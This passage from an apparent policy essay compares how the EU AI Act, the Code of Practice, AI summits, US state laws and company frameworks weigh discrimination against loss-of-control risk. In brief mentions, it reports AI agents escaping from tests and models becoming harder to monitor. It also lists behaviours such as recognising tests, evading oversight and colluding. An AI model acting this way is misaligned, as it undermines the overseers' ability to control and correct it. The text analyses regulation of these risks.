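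Bareis and colleagues see the Code as an example of how concern about existential risk has influenced policy. They note that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in a speech in September 2023, and that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI safety, later chaired one of the Code's working groups. This shows that people who worry about existential risk had access, but a chair is only one of many people who shape such a text, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired another group. The early drafts are better evidence for the critics, because they show that the drafters at one point ranked fundamental rights below loss of control.

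### Why the rules on high-risk uses start later

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The duties for many high-risk uses were due to start on the same day, but less than a week earlier an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

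The delay may last longer for some people than these dates suggest. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the new duties will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the December date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. If a firm started selling a lending program in November 2027 and never changed it much, a bank could keep using it for years outside these rules. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

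This looks like evidence for the distraction argument, since the rules on frontier models went ahead while the rules that protect job and loan applicants were delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instead attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Providers need the standards to know, for example, how much testing for bias is enough. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

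The explanation is plausible. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected its systemic-risk obligations to apply to only 5 to 15 providers, whereas the high-risk rules cover a huge variety of employers, schools, police forces and product makers. Rules for a dozen similar companies are much easier to finish on time. But this isn't a full answer to the critics, because the Commission used a temporary code for general-purpose models while the technical standards were unfinished, and it might have tried something similar for the most common high-risk uses.

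The same amending law strengthened some protections against present harms by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for breaking this ban, compared with €300 million for failing to assess its model for loss of control.

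The law also helps settle the conflict between fairness and privacy that most ethics guidelines leave open. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this to other providers and to organisations that use AI. Companies must first consider whether other data would work, limit who sees the sensitive data, and delete it promptly. However, Orrick notes that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

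The dates are therefore weak evidence of what European lawmakers care about most. They matter more to the people the delayed rules would protect. Someone who loses a job in early 2027 because of a biased program can still use ordinary discrimination law, but cannot rely on the Act's duties to test the program and keep it under human oversight. Until those duties apply, they cannot make up for the Code's weaker treatment of discrimination.

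Another duty that starts in December 2027 could also help. Before using certain high-risk systems, some organisations will have to assess how the systems might affect fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator. The Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026 and is accepting comments until January 2027.

### The first questions to companies

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One covered safety and security, including whether outside experts had tested companies' models. The office sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, asking how they complied with copyright law. The office therefore looked beyond extreme risks, although neither set was mainly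 about discrimination.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests, as in the Hugging Face incident. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies did not always know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

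Loss of control has thus become a routine subject of regulatory correspondence, which would have surprised many people who wrote guidelines in 2018. But it is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act was designed mainly for products that companies offer to others, and a model in a laboratory may not yet be one.

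The Code partly addresses this, since signatories agree to assess risks throughout development. But most of this early assessment can be light, and the full process is required only before release. Torchio and Goodgeri warned in 2025 that regulators would not receive a full report until the model was released, when it might be too late. Their warning now looks well judged, because a model can attack another company without ever being released.

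Campaigners disagree more about which of these rules to enforce first than about whether to enforce them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several AI safety organisations and researchers, including Stuart Russell, urged European leaders to fully enforce the rules on frontier models. They also want officials to be able to check companies' claims about their own models. Checking claims about bias in a similar way would serve the other set of concerns, but Uuk's summary of the letter does not mention this.

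### From Bletchley to New Delhi

International meetings have produced texts that are broader but much less binding. The declaration from Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 mentions fairness, bias and privacy as well as possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. It was more balanced than the summit's programme, which concentrated on extreme risks. But governments that signed it face no penalty if they do nothing about either kind of harm.

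The Seoul summit of May 2024 was still largely about safety, and several leading companies promised there to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Later hosts moved the emphasis away from safety, as the names of their meetings suggest. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the closing statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and emphasized development and wider access to the technology.

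The words "action" and "impact" also suit governments that mainly want investment, so this is not a victory for AI ethics over AI safety. A summit that spends less time on extinction may give more time to data centres and economic growth, which does not help people whom a biased program has rejected.

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio. The first full edition, published in January 2025, discusses bias and loss of control together, as two ways AI can malfunction. It also covers privacy, copyright, jobs and the environment.

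The second edition, published in February 2026, concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems. It has sections on loss of control, cyberattacks, jobs and human autonomy, but none specifically on bias or privacy. This narrower scope avoids repeating what other researchers have documented, but it also makes the report a poor guide to overall priorities, since a minister who read nothing else might conclude that discrimination was no longer a problem.

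### American states and the White House

California's first attempt to regulate frontier developers, SB 1047, was divisive. The bill would have required safety tests and made companies liable for some catastrophic harms. Bareis and colleagues note that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft it and that it referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Critics complained that such bills steered attention towards speculative threats. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

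In September 2025 he signed a more modest law, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law's list of ways this could happen includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also covers severe harm from frontier models.

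Discrimination rarely happens in a single incident. If a hiring program unfairly rejected 100,000 people over five years, the total harm could be enormous, but it would not fit California's definition of catastrophic risk. Some other state laws do address such harms. Illinois, for example, amended its Human Rights Act so that from January 2026 employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or job applicants. Like the EU, the states usually address the two concerns in separate rules, but the states put those rules in separate statutes.

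The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is much weaker than any of these laws, because its commitments are voluntary.

### Company safety frameworks

Company frameworks have mostly kept the two sets of concerns separate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The harm from a tracked ability must be sudden or impossible to remedy. Biased lending would usually fail this test because its harm is gradual and a bank can compensate at least some of the victims.

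Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also been about catastrophic risks since its first version in 2023. Both companies deal with fairness and privacy elsewhere, through rules for customers, choices in training and tests they publish with new models. These measures may well help more people from day to day than the frameworks do, but they have a different function. A framework sets out what a company should do before developing a dangerous model further or releasing it, whereas a usage rule prohibits customers from discriminating.

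Suppose a company found just before a release that its model could help people attack power stations, and that it recommended worse pain relief for women than for men. The framework could require the company to delay the release because of the first problem, but not the second. Managers might still delay it over the second if they cared enough or feared a scandal.

The European Code could change this, because it requires signatories to have a framework that covers every systemic risk they identify. A company that decided medical discrimination was a systemic risk would have to assess it, decide whether it was acceptable and reduce it if not. By September 2025, most Western providers of general-purpose models had supported the Code or said they would, according to Torchio and Goodgeri, and only one of the largest companies had refused. The effect will depend on how often companies choose to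 treat discrimination as systemic, which they have an obvious reason to avoid because it adds to their obligations.

The table compares the main texts. "Partly" means a text mentions a concern but doesn't always require a company to act on it.

| Text | Present harms | Loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes | Only through human oversight | Fines, but most duties start in December 2027 or later |
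| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Partly | Yes | Fines since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice | Partly | Yes | Voluntary, but linked to the Act |
| Bletchley declaration | Yes | Yes | None |
| California's SB 53 | No, unless catastrophic | Yes | Fines |
| Illinois employment law | Yes | No | Legal claims by workers and applicants |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Only if severe | Partly, through self-improvement | The company's own decision |

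### Do any of these texts distinguish forms of superintelligence?

None of these texts distinguishes between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. The Code comes closest, because its list of things that can make a model dangerous includes signs of all three. It mentions computing power that lets a model work faster, many processes running in parallel, and models that collude with one another. It also mentions the abilities to recognise a test, evade human oversight and improve itself, which would be especially worrying in a mind better than ours. Its entry on risks that develop faster than people can respond also fits the concern about speed.

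The Code's list does not depend on Bostrom's categories, and a regulator can ask about speed without deciding whether a system is superintelligent. But the Code doesn't connect different sources of danger to different remedies, such as slowing down a fast model or limiting the number of copies of a model that tends to collude.

The Code also covers collectives poorly when their agents come from different companies. Each signatory assesses the risks from its own model, taking into account how that model interacts with others. If agents from five companies together emptied an aquifer or cut off lending to a town, every company might have missed the danger despite assessing its own model honestly.
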